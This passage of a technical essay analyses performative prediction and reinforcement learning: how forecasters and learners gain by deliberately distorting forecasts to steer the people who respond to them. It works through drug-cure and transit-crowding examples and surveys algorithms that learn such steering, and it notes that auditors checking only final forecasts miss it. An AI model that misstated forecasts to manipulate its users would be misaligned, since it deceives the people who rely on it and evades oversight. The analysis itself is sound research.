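A longer horizon also acts indirectly by increasing the exaggeration in later rounds, which makes it more valuable to move the population now. Tsoy and colleagues find that the bias grows with the horizon. The next example uses a drug with weaker influence, α = 0.1, to keep all forecasts away from the ends of the scale. The other numbers are the same as in the main example (β = 0.56, a natural cure rate of 70%). At γ = 0.9, with losses measured before the response, the first forecast depends on the horizon as follows.

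| Horizon H | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | No end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First forecast | 70.0% | 71.8% | 72.9% | 73.6% | 74.0% | 74.6% |

More than half of the eventual exaggeration appears by the third round of planning. Extending the plan from five rounds to an infinite horizon adds only about half a point.

With a longer horizon, the forecasts rise, level off and then fall. If a company has a horizon of 20 rounds, its forecasts start at 74.6%, climb to about 76%, and stay near there for most of the rounds. Its last five forecasts are about 75.4%, 75.0%, 74.2%, 73.0% and 70.9%. The last is accurate because the cure rate is also 70.9% by then.

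Control theorists call this the turnpike property, after drivers who take a detour to reach a fast road and leave it only near their destination. *Turnpike Properties in Optimal Control* (Faulwasser and Grüne, 2020) traces early observations of it to work in economics by Frank Ramsey in 1928 and John von Neumann in 1938. For many problems, the best path from any starting state approaches the same steady state, stays close to it for most of the horizon and may leave it at the end. An auditor who examined only the final forecasts of the 20-round company would underestimate how much it had steered.

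### Between the stable pair and the best fixed model

With no last round, the company settles at a resting point that depends on its discount factor. If α is positive, a constant forecast θ eventually produces a frequency of Aθ + (1 − A)π. Combining this with θ = p/(1 − M) gives

θ = (1 − A)π / (1 − A − M),

as long as the result lies within the scale. For the drug with α = 0.1, the resting forecasts are as follows.

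| γ | Loss measured before response | Loss measured after response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.0% | 73.0% |
| 0.5 | 72.0% | 74.4% |
| 0.9 | 76.1% | 77.1% |
| 0.99 | 78.1% | 78.2% |
| limit at 1 | 78.3% | 78.3% |

At γ = 0, scoring before the response gives M = 0 and θ = π, so the company rests at the stable pair. As γ approaches 1, M approaches A under both ways of scoring, and the resting forecast approaches the best fixed forecast, (1 − A)π/(1 − 2A). A company that repeatedly minimizes its one-round loss, scored after the response, and ignores how much of that response carries over ends up at the 73.0% forecast in the top right corner, which is neither the stable forecast nor the best fixed one.

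The best fixed forecast lies strictly between 0% and 100% only if A is below ½ and the natural frequency is not too extreme. In the main example, A is 0.68, so the best fixed forecast is 100%. The formula gives θ = 0.064/(0.318 − M), which reaches 100% when M is 0.19. This gives the previous section's threshold of about 0.47 for γ, and raising γ further does not change the resting forecast.

A similar condition holds for other smooth losses and responses when the state is a single number d. Let c_θ and c_d be the slopes of one round's cost with respect to the forecast and the state, and T_θ and T_d the slopes of the next state with respect to the same two. A forecaster at rest satisfies

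c_θ + [γT_θ/(1 − γT_d)] c_d = 0.

The bracketed term is the total discounted effect on later states of a small change in the forecast. At γ = 0 it is zero, and the equation gives the one-round optimum. At γ = 1 it equals the full change in the settled state, and the equation becomes the condition for the best fixed model.

Economists call this kind of result the modified golden rule. In a standard growth model, the "golden rule" capital stock is the one that allows the highest constant consumption. A planner who discounts the future settles on a smaller stock, where the return on capital after depreciation equals 1/γ − 1, or 5.3% a year at γ = 0.95. Exaggerating a forecast is also an investment, since the company gives up accuracy now to have predictable patients later, and discounting makes it stop short of the best fixed forecast. At γ = 0.9, even a company that starts at 78.3% drifts down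 towards 76.1%, because it values the accuracy it regains at once more than the predictability it loses later. *A New Dissipativity Condition for Asymptotic Stability of Discounted Economic MPC* (2021), which studies controllers that replan at every step, also concludes that the optimal steady state generally depends on the discount factor.

### Very patient forecasters

A firm that doesn't want to choose a discount factor can minimize its average loss per round over an infinite future. Losses in any finite period don't affect this average. A firm that announced 0% for a hundred rounds and then switched to the best fixed forecast would have the same average loss as one that used that forecast from the start.

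Blackwell optimality is a stricter criterion. A policy is Blackwell-optimal if it has the lowest discounted loss for every γ above some value below 1. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, explain why such a policy always exists if there are finitely many states and actions, as David Blackwell proved in 1962:

1. From a given starting state, the discounted total under any fixed policy is a ratio of two polynomials in γ.
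2. The difference between two policies' totals is also such a ratio, so it is either always zero or zero at only finitely many values of γ.
3. With finitely many policies and states, there is a largest γ below 1 at which any two policies swap places. A policy that is optimal just above this value stays optimal all the way to 1.

In the workshop example from the first section, the owner is indifferent between servicing the machine and skipping it at γ = 0.5. Servicing is better at every higher γ, so it is Blackwell-optimal, and an owner with γ = 0.6 makes the same choice as one with γ = 0.999. Grand-Clément and Petrik call this cutoff, here 0.5, the Blackwell discount factor. They prove an upper bound on it that is below 1 for any finite problem whose costs and probabilities are rational numbers. Every Blackwell-optimal policy also has the best long-run average, but a policy with the best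 long-run average may not be Blackwell-optimal.

When there are finitely many possible forecasts and states, Blackwell's theorem guarantees an optimal policy that stops changing once γ passes some value below 1. The theorem does not apply here because the drug company can announce any number between 0% and 100%. For the drug with α = 0.1, the resting forecast keeps rising as γ approaches 1 and never quite reaches the best fixed forecast.

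*Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) recommends setting γ above the Blackwell discount factor but not too close to 1. When numerical precision is limited, a γ extremely close to 1 can hide finer differences between policies that have the same long-run average reward.

These limits assume that the weight on later losses shrinks by the same factor every round. With hyperbolic discounting, the weights shrink more and more slowly, for example as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4. They add up to infinity, so any finite number of early rounds eventually makes up a negligible share of the total. *Long run stochastic control problems with general discounting* (Stettner, 2023) proves that a policy with the best plain average then also has the best weighted average. The theorem requires enough randomness that, from any two states and under any two actions, the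 possible next states overlap by at least a fixed amount. The drug model's cure rate moves without randomness, so it does not meet this condition. The theorem still shows that discounting alone need not keep a forecaster from the best long-run policy.

A firm that cares only about settled performance can also look for the best fixed decision directly. In *Decision-Dependent Stochastic Optimization*, He, Bolognani and colleagues (2025) consider a political party that adjusts its positions to match voters' opinions while those opinions react to the party. Repeatedly fitting the latest polls can lead to a suboptimal position because it ignores how the party's position affects the opinions voters eventually settle on. Their algorithm adds a second term to each update, based on how sensitive these settled opinions are to the party's position. The two terms correspond to c_θ and to the bracketed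 term at γ = 1. The algorithm needs only this sensitivity, not a full model of how opinions change.

### Steering that pays only after several steps

In the linear model, even a tiny exaggeration brings some benefit in the next round. With other populations, the benefit may come only after the forecaster has exaggerated for some time. Suppose a transit agency forecasts how full its trains will be. If it overstates crowding on the busiest trains for k weeks, commuters form new, more regular habits that continue without further distortion. If it stops earlier, they return to their old habits.

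Let the distortion add c to the agency's loss in each of the k weeks, and let the new habits save g in every later week. The discounted cost is c(1 − γ^k)/(1 − γ) and the discounted saving is gγ^k/(1 − γ). The campaign therefore pays if

γ^k > c/(c + g).

With c = 0.05 and g = 0.20, the right side is 0.2. The last column of the table below shows the shortest horizon at which the campaign is worthwhile for an agency that does not discount.

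| Weeks of distortion k | Campaign pays if γ exceeds | Shortest horizon without discounting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 2 weeks |
| 5 | 0.72 | 7 weeks |
| 20 | 0.92 | 26 weeks |

An agency with γ = 0.9 would accept a five-week campaign and reject a 20-week one, though the weekly cost and saving are the same. The longest campaign it would accept is 15 weeks.

New habits may not last, however. If the saving survives from each week to the next with probability ρ, its expected discounted value falls to gγ^k/(1 − γρ). At γ = 0.9 and k = 5, the campaign is worthwhile only if ρ is above about 0.47, so habits that last two weeks on average are enough. At γ = 0.95, a 20-week campaign is worthwhile only if ρ is above about 0.94, which means habits must last more than 15 weeks on average.

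The agency needs the new habits to last, but if the old habits are also persistent, k is larger and the required γ is higher.

Grüne and Krügel (2021), in *Local turnpike analysis using local dissipativity for discrete time discounted optimal control*, discuss the general version of this problem. Without discounting, if a controller can move a system between two steady states with different costs, moving to the lower-cost one is always worthwhile over a long enough horizon. With discounting, the later reduction in costs may never offset the cost of moving, so staying at the higher-cost steady state forever can be optimal. Economists have known this at least since Skiba and Dechert and Nishimura. Grüne and Krügel derive two bounds on the discount factor, γ₁ and γ₂. At or below γ₂, every optimal path that starts near the locally optimal steady state stays near it, while above γ₂, leaving may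 be optimal. At or above γ₁, every optimal path that stays near that steady state also converges to it. If γ₁ is no larger than γ₂, both guarantees hold for any γ between them.

This steering responds more sharply to small changes in the objective than the drug company's does. For the drug with α = 0.1, extending the horizon from six rounds to seven raises the first forecast by less than 0.2 percentage points. For an undiscounted agency that needs a five-week campaign, extending the horizon from six weeks to seven changes the best plan from no distortion to five weeks of distortion. A designer who tried horizons of up to six weeks would see no sign of the incentive. I therefore think a small bias at a short horizon is weak evidence that a longer horizon is safe, unless the designer also knows that the population has no tipping points.

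### When accurate forecasts are optimal

A forecaster has no reason to steer in three situations:

- Forecasts have no influence on the population (α = 0). Persistence and patience then make no difference, because M is zero.
- Forecasts influence people, but no effect reaches an outcome that counts in the objective. If the company measures losses before the response, this happens when the people who respond leave before the next forecast, when the horizon is one round, or when γ = 0.
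- The population is equally predictable in every state. Moving it then cannot lower the best achievable loss. The house-price forecast that raises the average price without changing the spread is an example, provided the forecaster can match the price it produces.

These conditions explain why a forecaster may need no penalty or special training to remain accurate. A population at 50% can appear to meet the third condition when it does not. Suppose the natural cure rate in the main example is 50% and γ = 0.9. Announcing 50% forever satisfies the first-order condition because every term in it is zero. The loss is 0.25 per round, and the discounted total is 2.5. A company that announces 100% forever has a loss of 0.50 in the first round, but the cure rate gradually rises to 84% and the discounted total is 2.28. A large, sustained change from 50% reduces the total loss because other states are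 more predictable, even though a small change brings no first-order benefit.

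## Learning to steer when the population's response is unknown

The planners in the previous sections mostly knew how the population responds to forecasts. A forecaster that always publishes its best estimate may never find this out. In the drug example with β = 0.8, the cure rate follows

r′ = 0.8r + 0.04q + 0.12.

If the company always announces the current rate, then q = r, and its records show only that r′ = 0.84r + 0.12. The records would be the same if patients ignored forecasts and the cure rate moved 16% of the way to 75% each round. Sampling error makes the forecasts vary slightly, but with 10,000 patients per round this typically moves the next cure rate by less than 0.02 percentage points.

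To tell the two drugs apart, the company has to announce something other than its best estimate. Suppose the cure rate is 75% and the company announces 100% for one round. The next rate is 76% if patients respond and 75% if they don't. With 10,000 patients, that difference is a little over two standard errors. If the forecast is scored before patients respond, the experiment adds 0.0625 to the company's loss. Moving permanently from 75% to the best fixed forecast eventually saves 0.0042 per round, so it takes about 15 rounds of that saving to make up for the experiment. If patients respond, the experiment also changes the population that the company has to forecast next.

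Chen and Hanasusanto study a decision maker that has only one population and cannot reset it to try another action from the same starting point. It can learn the response only for the combinations of population state and action that have occurred, unless it makes assumptions that let it extrapolate.

Experiments do less harm in a population without memory, because a bad trial raises the loss for only one round and doesn't worsen the starting point for later decisions. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) studies populations of this kind, which respond to the current model and also drift for outside reasons. The learner slightly perturbs its models to estimate how the population responds. If the performative risk is convex in every round, the learner's total excess loss over T rounds, compared with the moving performative optimum, grows at most like √T(1 + D), where D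 is the distance the optimum travels.

### Regret over one trajectory

Chen and Hanasusanto measure a learner by its regret, which is the total reward that a planner who knows the response and observes the state exactly would collect over H rounds from the same starting population, minus the learner's total. The planner's population changes in response to the planner's own decisions, so if the learner damages its population in round 3, its lower rewards in all later rounds count as regret. The no-regret guarantee of Farina and Perdomo does not account for this damage.

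The learner's average shortfall per round shrinks to zero if regret grows more slowly than H, but stays fixed if regret grows in proportion to H.

### Optimistic planning with a linear model

The learner summarises the population by a statistic x, such as the cure rate, and assumes that

reward = w·Ψ(x, a) and next state = WΦ(x, a),

where a is the action. The learner knows the feature lists Ψ and Φ but not the coefficients w and W. For the drug, Φ is (r, q, 1) and W is (0.8, 0.04, 0.12). The features can include curved terms such as q², as long as the unknown coefficients enter linearly. A forecaster usually knows its own loss function, so it mainly has to learn W.

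The learner samples n people to estimate the state. Its action depends on the errors in that sample, so it samples n more people to measure the reward. It then estimates the coefficients by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients, and keeps a confidence set of the coefficients that remain plausible. This set is narrow in directions the learner has tried often. If a company has always announced the current rate, for example, the set is narrow for the sum of persistence and influence but wide for each separately.

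The learner then chooses an action and a plausible model together. With h rounds left, it solves

V(x, h) = max over a and plausible (w, W) of { w·Ψ(x, a) + V(WΦ(x, a), h − 1) }.

This is a Bellman equation in which the planner also picks the most favourable model. The action is good if that model is right, and if the model is wrong, the outcome tends to contradict it, so the learner can rule it out. A drug company that plans this way raises its forecast above 75%, because in some plausible models its forecasts strongly influence the cure rate, and then checks whether the cure rate rises too.

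### Recoverability

An optimistic learner can also drive its population into a bad state because a wrong model made that state look attractive. Chen and Hanasusanto therefore assume that the population is recoverable. For any two states x and y and any action at x, some action at y must satisfy two conditions:

- The two rewards differ by at most C times the distance between x and y.
- The two next states are at most κ times as far apart as x and y were, with κ below 1.

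A learner that ends up at y instead of x can then imitate the plan it would have followed from x. It loses at most C times the distance between x and y in the first round, at most κ times that in the next, and so on, for a total of at most C/(1 − κ) times the distance. A small error in predicting the next state therefore causes only a small loss, even over a long horizon.

In the drug example, if two companies announce the same forecast, the gap between their cure rates shrinks by the factor β each round, so κ = β. No choice of forecasts improves on this for every pair of states, because if the company with the higher cure rate announces 100%, the other cannot announce more to catch up. The expected loss changes by at most one unit per unit of r, so C = 1. An error of one percentage point in the state therefore adds at most 0.05 to the total expected loss when β = 0.8, and at most 1 when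 β = 0.99.

Recoverability is meant to be broader than forgetting, since a controller might push back a population that would otherwise drift away. But by the triangle inequality, the condition Chen and Hanasusanto give for linear dynamics with bounded actions holds only for populations that already contract without correction.

The simpler algorithm requires every model in the confidence set to be recoverable, while a second algorithm requires this only of the true population. The second algorithm lists combinations of an action, a plausible reward and a plausible next state, then deletes any combination that lacks a match at one or more other states. Each deletion can remove another combination's match, so the algorithm repeats the check until nothing changes. The remaining combinations form the "recoverable core". On a fine enough grid, the core still contains a close approximation of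 the true response, so the planner can stay optimistic without acting on predictions that would be hard to recover from.

### What the regret consists of

The regret bound for the second algorithm has five parts. The growth rates below leave out constants and most logarithmic factors.

| Part | Why it arises | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Replanning | The planner's values change when it updates its confidence set | log H |
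| Reward learning | The reward coefficients are unknown | √H |
| Transition learning | The transition coefficients are unknown | √H |
| State estimation | The learner acts on a sample average | H/√n |
| Grid | The planner rounds states, actions and rewards | H × grid spacing |

The replanning part stays small because the learner updates its plan only when a measure of its accumulated information has doubled. The transition part has a factor of C/(1 − κ), so it is larger when the population is more persistent.

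With a fixed sample size and grid, the last two parts of the bound grow in proportion to H, so the bound no longer shows that the average shortfall goes to zero. It does so only if the sample size grows somewhat faster than the square of log H and the grid becomes finer. Chen and Hanasusanto prove that a total shortfall of order H/√n is unavoidable in a different problem, where the population is redrawn at random every round. They note that this proof does not settle whether it is unavoidable when the population evolves predictably, because a learner can then use old samples to improve its estimate of the current state.

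The learner also has to know C and κ in advance, which is awkward when it doesn't know how the population responds. Computation is another obstacle, since one direct pass of the deletion step can take 10 billion comparisons with 100 grid states and 1,000 combinations at each.

### When one action decides everything

Without some form of recoverability, no algorithm can guarantee low regret. Chen and Hanasusanto prove this with two worlds that look identical until the learner acts. The learner first picks a number a between −1 and 1, which permanently fixes the population's state u. In one world u = a, and in the other u = −a. Every later round gives a reward of (1 + u)/2, whatever the learner does.

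Over 101 rounds, an informed planner picks the right sign and collects a total of 100 after the first round. A learner that picks a = 1 collects 100 in one world and nothing in the other, while one that picks a = 0 collects 50 in both. Any choice, including a random one, has an expected regret of at least 50 in one of the worlds. For H rounds, this lower bound is (H − 1)/2.

A larger sample would not help, because there is no response to observe before the first action. After that action, unless it picked 0, the learner can tell which world it is in but can no longer use the knowledge. The example violates recoverability because two different values of u stay the same distance apart forever.

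The theorem shows that some condition of this kind is needed, but not necessarily this one. It describes the worst case for a learner with no outside evidence. If experience with similar populations made the first world 90% likely, picking a = 1 would give an expected regret of 10 instead of 50.

A population can satisfy the condition and still be irreversible in practice. At β = 0.99, about 61% of a disturbance remains after 50 rounds, so a theorem about eventual recovery is of little use for a forecaster that will operate for only that long.

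### Experiments with and without planning

Chen and Hanasusanto tested the deletion step on a simulated population with

x′ = 0.7x + 0.1a and reward x + 1.2a − 2a².

When many rounds remain, the best action is about 0.38, compared with 0.30 for a planner that counts only the current reward. The experiment gave the learners a misleading transition feature that is large when x is near 0 and a is near 1 but has a true coefficient of zero. Horizons ranged from 400 to 12,800 rounds, with 105 runs per algorithm at each horizon.

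A learner that planned with its point estimates tended to choose actions near zero, so it learned little about the effect of its actions. A learner using ordinary optimism explored more but wasted effort on the misleading feature. The algorithm with the recoverable core had lower median regret than either. Since the researchers designed the feature to mislead ordinary optimism, the experiment demonstrates the mechanism but provides little evidence of how often it would matter.

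For a more realistic test, the researchers used sales records from the Dominick's supermarket chain. Shoppers in the simulation remember a reference price, which moves each week towards the current price, and buy more when the current price is below it. A discount therefore raises sales now but lowers the reference price later. The researchers fitted this model to each of 39 products, simulated 100 weeks of pricing, and averaged the results over 20 runs per product.

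| Pricing policy | Mean profit |
|---|---|
| Current week only, point estimates | 3,286 |
| Current week only, optimistic | 3,355 |
| Planning ahead, point estimates | 3,641 |
| Planning ahead, optimistic | 3,703 |
| Planning ahead, full information | 3,969 |

Planning ahead with point estimates raised profit by 10.8% over the equivalent short-sighted policy and did better on 36 of the 39 products. Optimism added a further 1.7%. In this setting, accounting for shoppers' memory raised profit much more than deliberate exploration did.

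These gains are not estimates for an ordinary shop. The researchers started with 369 products, kept 39 that passed tests of data quality and model fit, then used a separate validation period to choose one store per product where reference prices mattered. The learners also knew the correct form of the shoppers' response and observed the reference price directly. The experiment left out the recoverable core because it was meant to compare optimistic planning with the simpler policies, not to study the deletion step.

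### Following the long-run response

He and colleagues need to know less because they optimise only the settled population. Their method requires only the long-run sensitivity s of the population to the decision, which is 0.2 in the drug example. The expected loss q² − 2qr + r has slope 2(q − r) in the forecast and 1 − 2q in the cure rate, so each update is

q ← q − η[2(q − r) + s(1 − 2q)],

where η is a small step size and r is the cure rate in the latest sample. At the stable forecast of 75%, the first term is zero and the second is −0.1, so the company raises its forecast. It eventually comes to rest at 83.3%, the best fixed forecast. With s = 0, the same updates stop at 75%.

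The company takes small steps to keep the population close to its settled state, and never has to wait for it to settle completely. He and colleagues prove that over T rounds the average squared slope of the long-run loss falls in proportion to 1/√T, as in ordinary stochastic gradient descent on a fixed population. This guarantees that the company approaches points where small changes bring no first-order improvement, though these may not include the best point overall.

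The method ignores losses during the transition, so the nine-round company would move towards 83.3% even though it should stay at 75%. The method also depends on a good estimate of s, and a company with a badly wrong estimate can do worse than one that doesn't steer at all. If the company believed that s was 0.6, the updates would push its forecast to 100%, where the loss is 0.2000, compared with 0.1875 at the stable forecast.

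He and colleagues point out that a decision maker can often learn the sensitivity from data. The decisions still have to vary, because records in which q always equals r are compatible with s = 0, s = 0.2 and much larger values. In their simulation of polarised voters, the party computes the sensitivity from a formula that contains the true coefficients of the voter model, so the simulation does not test whether a party could learn it.

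Their main theorems assume that the population contracts to a single settled state under every decision. The polarised voters do not satisfy this assumption, because those who initially like a position move towards it and those who dislike it move away. Each voter still approaches a single limit from a given starting opinion, so the long-run objective remains well defined. If several limits were possible, the objective would not be well defined, and He and colleagues expect that only local guarantees might hold.

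| Method | What it must know | What it optimises | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and Hanasusanto | Features of the response, C and κ | Total reward over H rounds | Irreversible populations, missing features, large state spaces |
| He and colleagues | Long-run sensitivity | Loss after the population settles | Costly transitions, several settled states |
| Lee and Zrnic | No model of the response, but the risk must be convex | Total loss relative to a moving optimum | Populations with memory, a rapidly moving optimum |

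### What an uninformed forecaster can plan

Small experiments can reveal small opportunities to steer, but they can miss interventions that reduce loss only after several steps. The transit agency in the previous section has to overstate crowding for five weeks before commuters change their habits for good. If it distorts its forecasts only slightly, or for only a week, its loss rises with no lasting benefit. A method that follows the local gradient of the loss would therefore return to accurate forecasts.

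An optimistic planner might try the full five weeks, but only if its features can represent such a change in habits. If its state includes current crowding but not how long the distortion has lasted, none of its plausible models contains the tipping point, and the agency cannot plan the campaign however long its horizon.

The agency needs records of a long distortion in its published forecasts to learn about the tipping point from its own population. A software fault that overstated crowding for five weeks would provide the same evidence as a deliberate experiment, and records from a similar city might too. A forecaster that has never experimented may therefore still have enough data to plan an intervention, if its training data include periods when published forecasts were wrong for reasons unrelated to the state of the population.

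## Learners that already plan: performative reinforcement learning and control

A reinforcement learning system already plans, because its objective adds up rewards over many steps. But it usually treats the decision problem as fixed, even though people may behave differently once they get used to its policy. In *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023) model this effect by having each deployed policy π produce a Markov decision problem M(π), whose rewards and transition probabilities both depend on π. Their examples are recommender systems that change how people use a platform and autonomous cars that change how pedestrians and other drivers behave.

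Write V(π′, π) for the expected discounted reward of policy π′ in the environment that π has produced.

- A policy π is performatively stable if no π′ has a higher V(π′, π) than π itself. It is the best policy for the environment it produces.
- A policy π is performatively optimal if it maximises V(π, π), so that each candidate counts in its own environment.

Mandal (2026) writes in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* that a rival policy in the comparison for stability "does not receive its own performative effect".

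Mandal and colleagues give a one-state example in which the stable and optimal policies differ. It can be pictured as a music app that plays unfamiliar songs a share θ of the time and old favourites otherwise. Listeners tire of unfamiliar songs as these become more common, but enjoy their favourites more when they hear them less often. An unfamiliar song earns a reward of 0.5 − 0.2θ and a favourite earns 0.5 + 0.2θ. Favourites earn more whenever θ is above zero, so the only stable policy is to play only favourites, for an average reward of 0.5. The optimal policy plays 25% unfamiliar songs and averages 0.525. At that share, favourites earn 0.55 and unfamiliar songs 0.45, so the policy is unstable because a retrained app would drop the unfamiliar songs.

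A larger discount factor doesn't close the gap between the stable and optimal policies. At γ = 0.9 they are worth 5.00 and 5.25 in total, and at γ = 0.99 they are worth 50.0 and 52.5. The stable policy is the same at both discount factors.

### Two horizons

The discount factor γ sets how far ahead a learner plans within one environment. Planning across redeployments has a separate horizon, so a learner can plan many steps ahead within an environment without looking past the current deployment.

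For example, for the drug with α = 0.1, a company with γ = 0.9 that measures losses before patients respond settles on a forecast of 76.1%, 4.7 points above the cure rate. Suppose patients eventually notice the exaggeration, and each point of exaggeration lowers α by 0.01. The company then measures the new α, solves its planning problem again, and redeploys.

| Deployment | Influence α when the company plans | Exaggeration it settles on |
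|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 4.7 points |
| 2 | 0.053 | 2.1 points |
| 3 | 0.079 | 3.5 points |
| 4 | 0.065 | 2.8 points |
| Limit | 0.070 | 3.0 points |

The limit is a stable policy. In every row the company accounts for how today's forecast affects all future cure rates, but not for how its policy affects trust. If it did, it would exaggerate by slightly less than 3.0 points, because a small reduction from the stable policy barely hurts the company in the current environment and makes patients more responsive to later forecasts.

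A performatively optimal policy accounts for the lost trust, but its objective still covers only one deployment. This is enough if the environment has no memory, by the same argument as for memoryless populations. If trust recovers slowly, the company would also have to add up its losses across deployments. It could merge the two horizons by including trust in the state, as planners over population distributions do. Some training set-ups merge them without anyone intending it.

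### Why retraining needs regularisation

The best policy usually picks a single action in each state, so a tiny change in rewards can change that action. Suppose a delivery firm sends a share θ of its vans along road A and the rest along road B, and each road earns 0.5 minus 0.2 times its share of the vans. If the firm starts at θ = 60%, road B earns slightly more, so retraining sends every van to B. Road A then earns more, so every later retraining moves all the vans to the other road.

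Mandal and colleagues prevent this with a penalty on concentration. Their learner chooses an occupancy measure m(s, a), the expected discounted number of times it takes action a in state s, and maximises

Σ m(s, a) r(s, a) − (λ/2) Σ m(s, a)².

For the delivery firm, with m scaled to add up to 1, each retraining now gives

next θ = ½ + (r_A − r_B)/(2λ),

cut off at 0 and 1. With λ = 0.4 the shares go from 60% to 45%, 52.5% and 48.8%, and they converge to an even split. With λ = 0.1 they go to 30%, 90% and 0%, and then alternate between the extremes as before.

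The penalty can also change the policy that retraining settles on. With λ = 0.4, the music app settles at 33% unfamiliar songs instead of none. This happens to raise its average reward to 0.522, because the optimal policy is also a mixture. In other problems, the penalty would favour mixing where it is harmful.

For a problem with S states, Mandal and colleagues prove that retraining converges if

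λ > 12 S^(3/2) (2ε_r + 5Sε_p)/(1 − γ)⁴,

where ε_r and ε_p bound how fast rewards and transition probabilities change with the occupancy measure. With ten states, γ = 0.9 and both sensitivities at 0.01, λ must exceed about two million. If each reward is at most 1, the total discounted reward is at most 10, so a penalty of that size would swamp it. Raising γ to 0.99 multiplies the required λ by another 10,000. Under this guarantee, a learner that plans further ahead inside each environment needs much more regularisation for the sequence of environments to settle.

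Their experiments suggest that the bound is very loose. In a small grid world, one agent steers a shared character towards a goal. Other agents adapt to its policy and can override its moves by incurring a penalty. With λ = 1, retraining converged unless the other agents reacted very sharply.

Retraining from data is also harder than in prediction, because a reinforcement learner gets data only on the actions it takes. Mandal and colleagues therefore assume that the deployed policy has some chance of taking each action that the next optimal policy would take.

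*Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (Mandal and Radanović, 2024) extends the convergence result to problems with very many states, provided that a few features determine the rewards and transitions. The theorem also requires the sensitivity of the transitions to stay below a bound, and stronger regularisation does not raise that bound.

### Environments that adjust gradually

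In *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024), the next environment depends on the current one as well as on the policy, as in Brown and colleagues' version of performative prediction. The parameter α bounds the effect of the policy on the next environment, and β bounds the effect of the current environment. As with the best fixed model, a policy's value is its reward once the environment has settled under it.

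They compare three retraining methods by the smallest λ that guarantees convergence, the number of retrainings, and the number of samples per deployment. A smaller λ brings the result closer to a solution of the original problem.

| Method | When it retrains | Data it uses | λ grows with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated retraining | Every round | Latest round | β |
| Delayed retraining | Every k rounds | Last of the k rounds | α |
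| Mixed delayed retraining | Every k rounds | All k rounds, with more from recent ones | α |

The last column refers to their finite-sample guarantees. Waiting helps most when people change slowly and each policy has a small immediate effect, because α is then much smaller than β. The delayed methods also retrain fewer times, though they may need more rounds in total.

The mixed method uses data that the delayed method throws away, so no single round has to supply the whole sample. Each round contributes v times as many samples as the one before. With k = 3 and v = 1.1, the three rounds supply 30%, 33% and 37% of the data. The theorem requires v to exceed 1/β, so it allows nearly equal shares only when the environment changes slowly and old data are still informative.

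Rank and colleagues tested the methods in a grid world where the second agent shifts gradually towards its best response. The mixed method settled fastest, whether that agent adapted quickly or slowly. They measured each policy's distance from the final policies of the same run, which shows how soon a method stops changing but not how much reward it earns.

A learner that settles faster can earn less reward. Suppose the music app has settled at its optimal 25%, and listeners' habits now move only 20% of the way to a new policy with each deployment. The app retrains without a penalty and drops unfamiliar songs. Its average reward rises from 0.525 to 0.540 in the first deployment, then falls to 0.532, 0.526 and 0.520 in the next three, and eventually to 0.500. A company that reviewed the change after three deployments would see a reward still above 0.525 and conclude that the change had worked.

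### From stability to optimality

Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, object that earlier methods all look for stable policies, which can be separated from the optimum by a constant gap. They credit this finding to Mandal and colleagues. The music app has such a gap, because retraining stays at 0.5 however often the company repeats it. This example proves only that a gap is possible, and there is none without influence.

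Chen and Huang's algorithm estimates the effect of a policy change by deploying pairs of slightly altered policies and measuring each one in the environment it produces. It then uses the differences in reward to decide how to change the policy. They prove that this reaches a policy arbitrarily close to the optimum if entropy regularisation, a reward for randomness, is strong enough relative to the environment's response.

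They tested their algorithm against retraining on a simulated problem with five states and four actions, where the reward for an action equals the probability that the policy chooses it. Both methods started from the uniform policy, under which all four actions are equally good. Retraining therefore never left that policy, while their algorithm found better ones.

Their guarantee does not cover this success. The theorem applies only when every policy at which the value's gradient is zero is optimal. The gradient is zero at the uniform policy by symmetry, but that policy is not optimal. It earns 0.94 per step, including the reward for randomness, while a policy that picks one action 90% of the time in every state earns 1.03. The algorithm moves away from the uniform policy because it takes steps of a fixed size even when the estimated gradient is close to zero.

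It also evaluated 2,000 altered policies per update for 401 updates. With real users, that would mean about 800,000 deployments, each long enough for people to respond.

Basu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Policy Gradient*, calculate the direction instead. An ordinary policy gradient method makes an action more likely if its advantage is positive, meaning that it does better than the policy's average in that state. Basu and colleagues show that when the environment depends on the policy, the gradient is the expected discounted sum of

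advantage × [∇log π(a | s) + ∇log P(s′ | s, a)] + ∇r(s, a),

where ∇ is the rate of change with the policy's parameters. The first term in the bracket is the ordinary one. The second accounts for the policy's effect on which states follow, and the last for its effect on rewards.

The music app has only one state, so the transition term is zero. As θ increases, the average reward changes at a rate of −0.4θ through the ordinary term and 0.2(1 − 2θ) through the reward term. At the stable policy, θ = 0, the ordinary term is zero, so standard training stops there. The reward term is 0.2, so the performative method starts to play unfamiliar songs. The two terms cancel at the optimum, θ = 25%. The ordinary term corresponds to the learning part of performative risk, and the reward term to the steering part.

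The extra terms require the learner to know how the environment responds to its policy. In their main analysis, Basu and colleagues assume a specific formula for that response, which gives them the derivatives directly.

Their convergence theorem is weak because it only guarantees a value that falls short of the optimum by at most a small error plus a constant of order 1/(1 − γ), which is as large as the values are. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.9, every policy is worth between −10 and 10, while the constant in their proof is at least 10.

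The better evidence comes from a test in the grid world of Mandal and colleagues, with 20 random seeds and 1,000 iterations. The performative gradient earned the most reward, followed by its entropy-regularised version, mixed delayed retraining and ordinary repeated retraining. The policy from repeated retraining hardly changed between iterations, while those from the gradient methods kept changing. Only the ranking is informative, because the plotted values are positive even though every reward Basu and colleagues describe is negative. The environment also responded immediately, so mixed delayed retraining could not exploit the slow adjustment it was designed for.

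### Local and global stability

Farina and Perdomo's stability guarantee for prediction holds even when people respond abruptly. Mandal (2026) shows that this guarantee only partly carries over to reinforcement learning.

Suppose a learner chooses between two actions at each of ten stages and earns a reward only if it survives all ten. In world A, action 1 is safe and action 2 has a 20% chance of ending the run. In world B, the risks are reversed. The environment always becomes whichever world gives the deployed policy the lower chance of survival.

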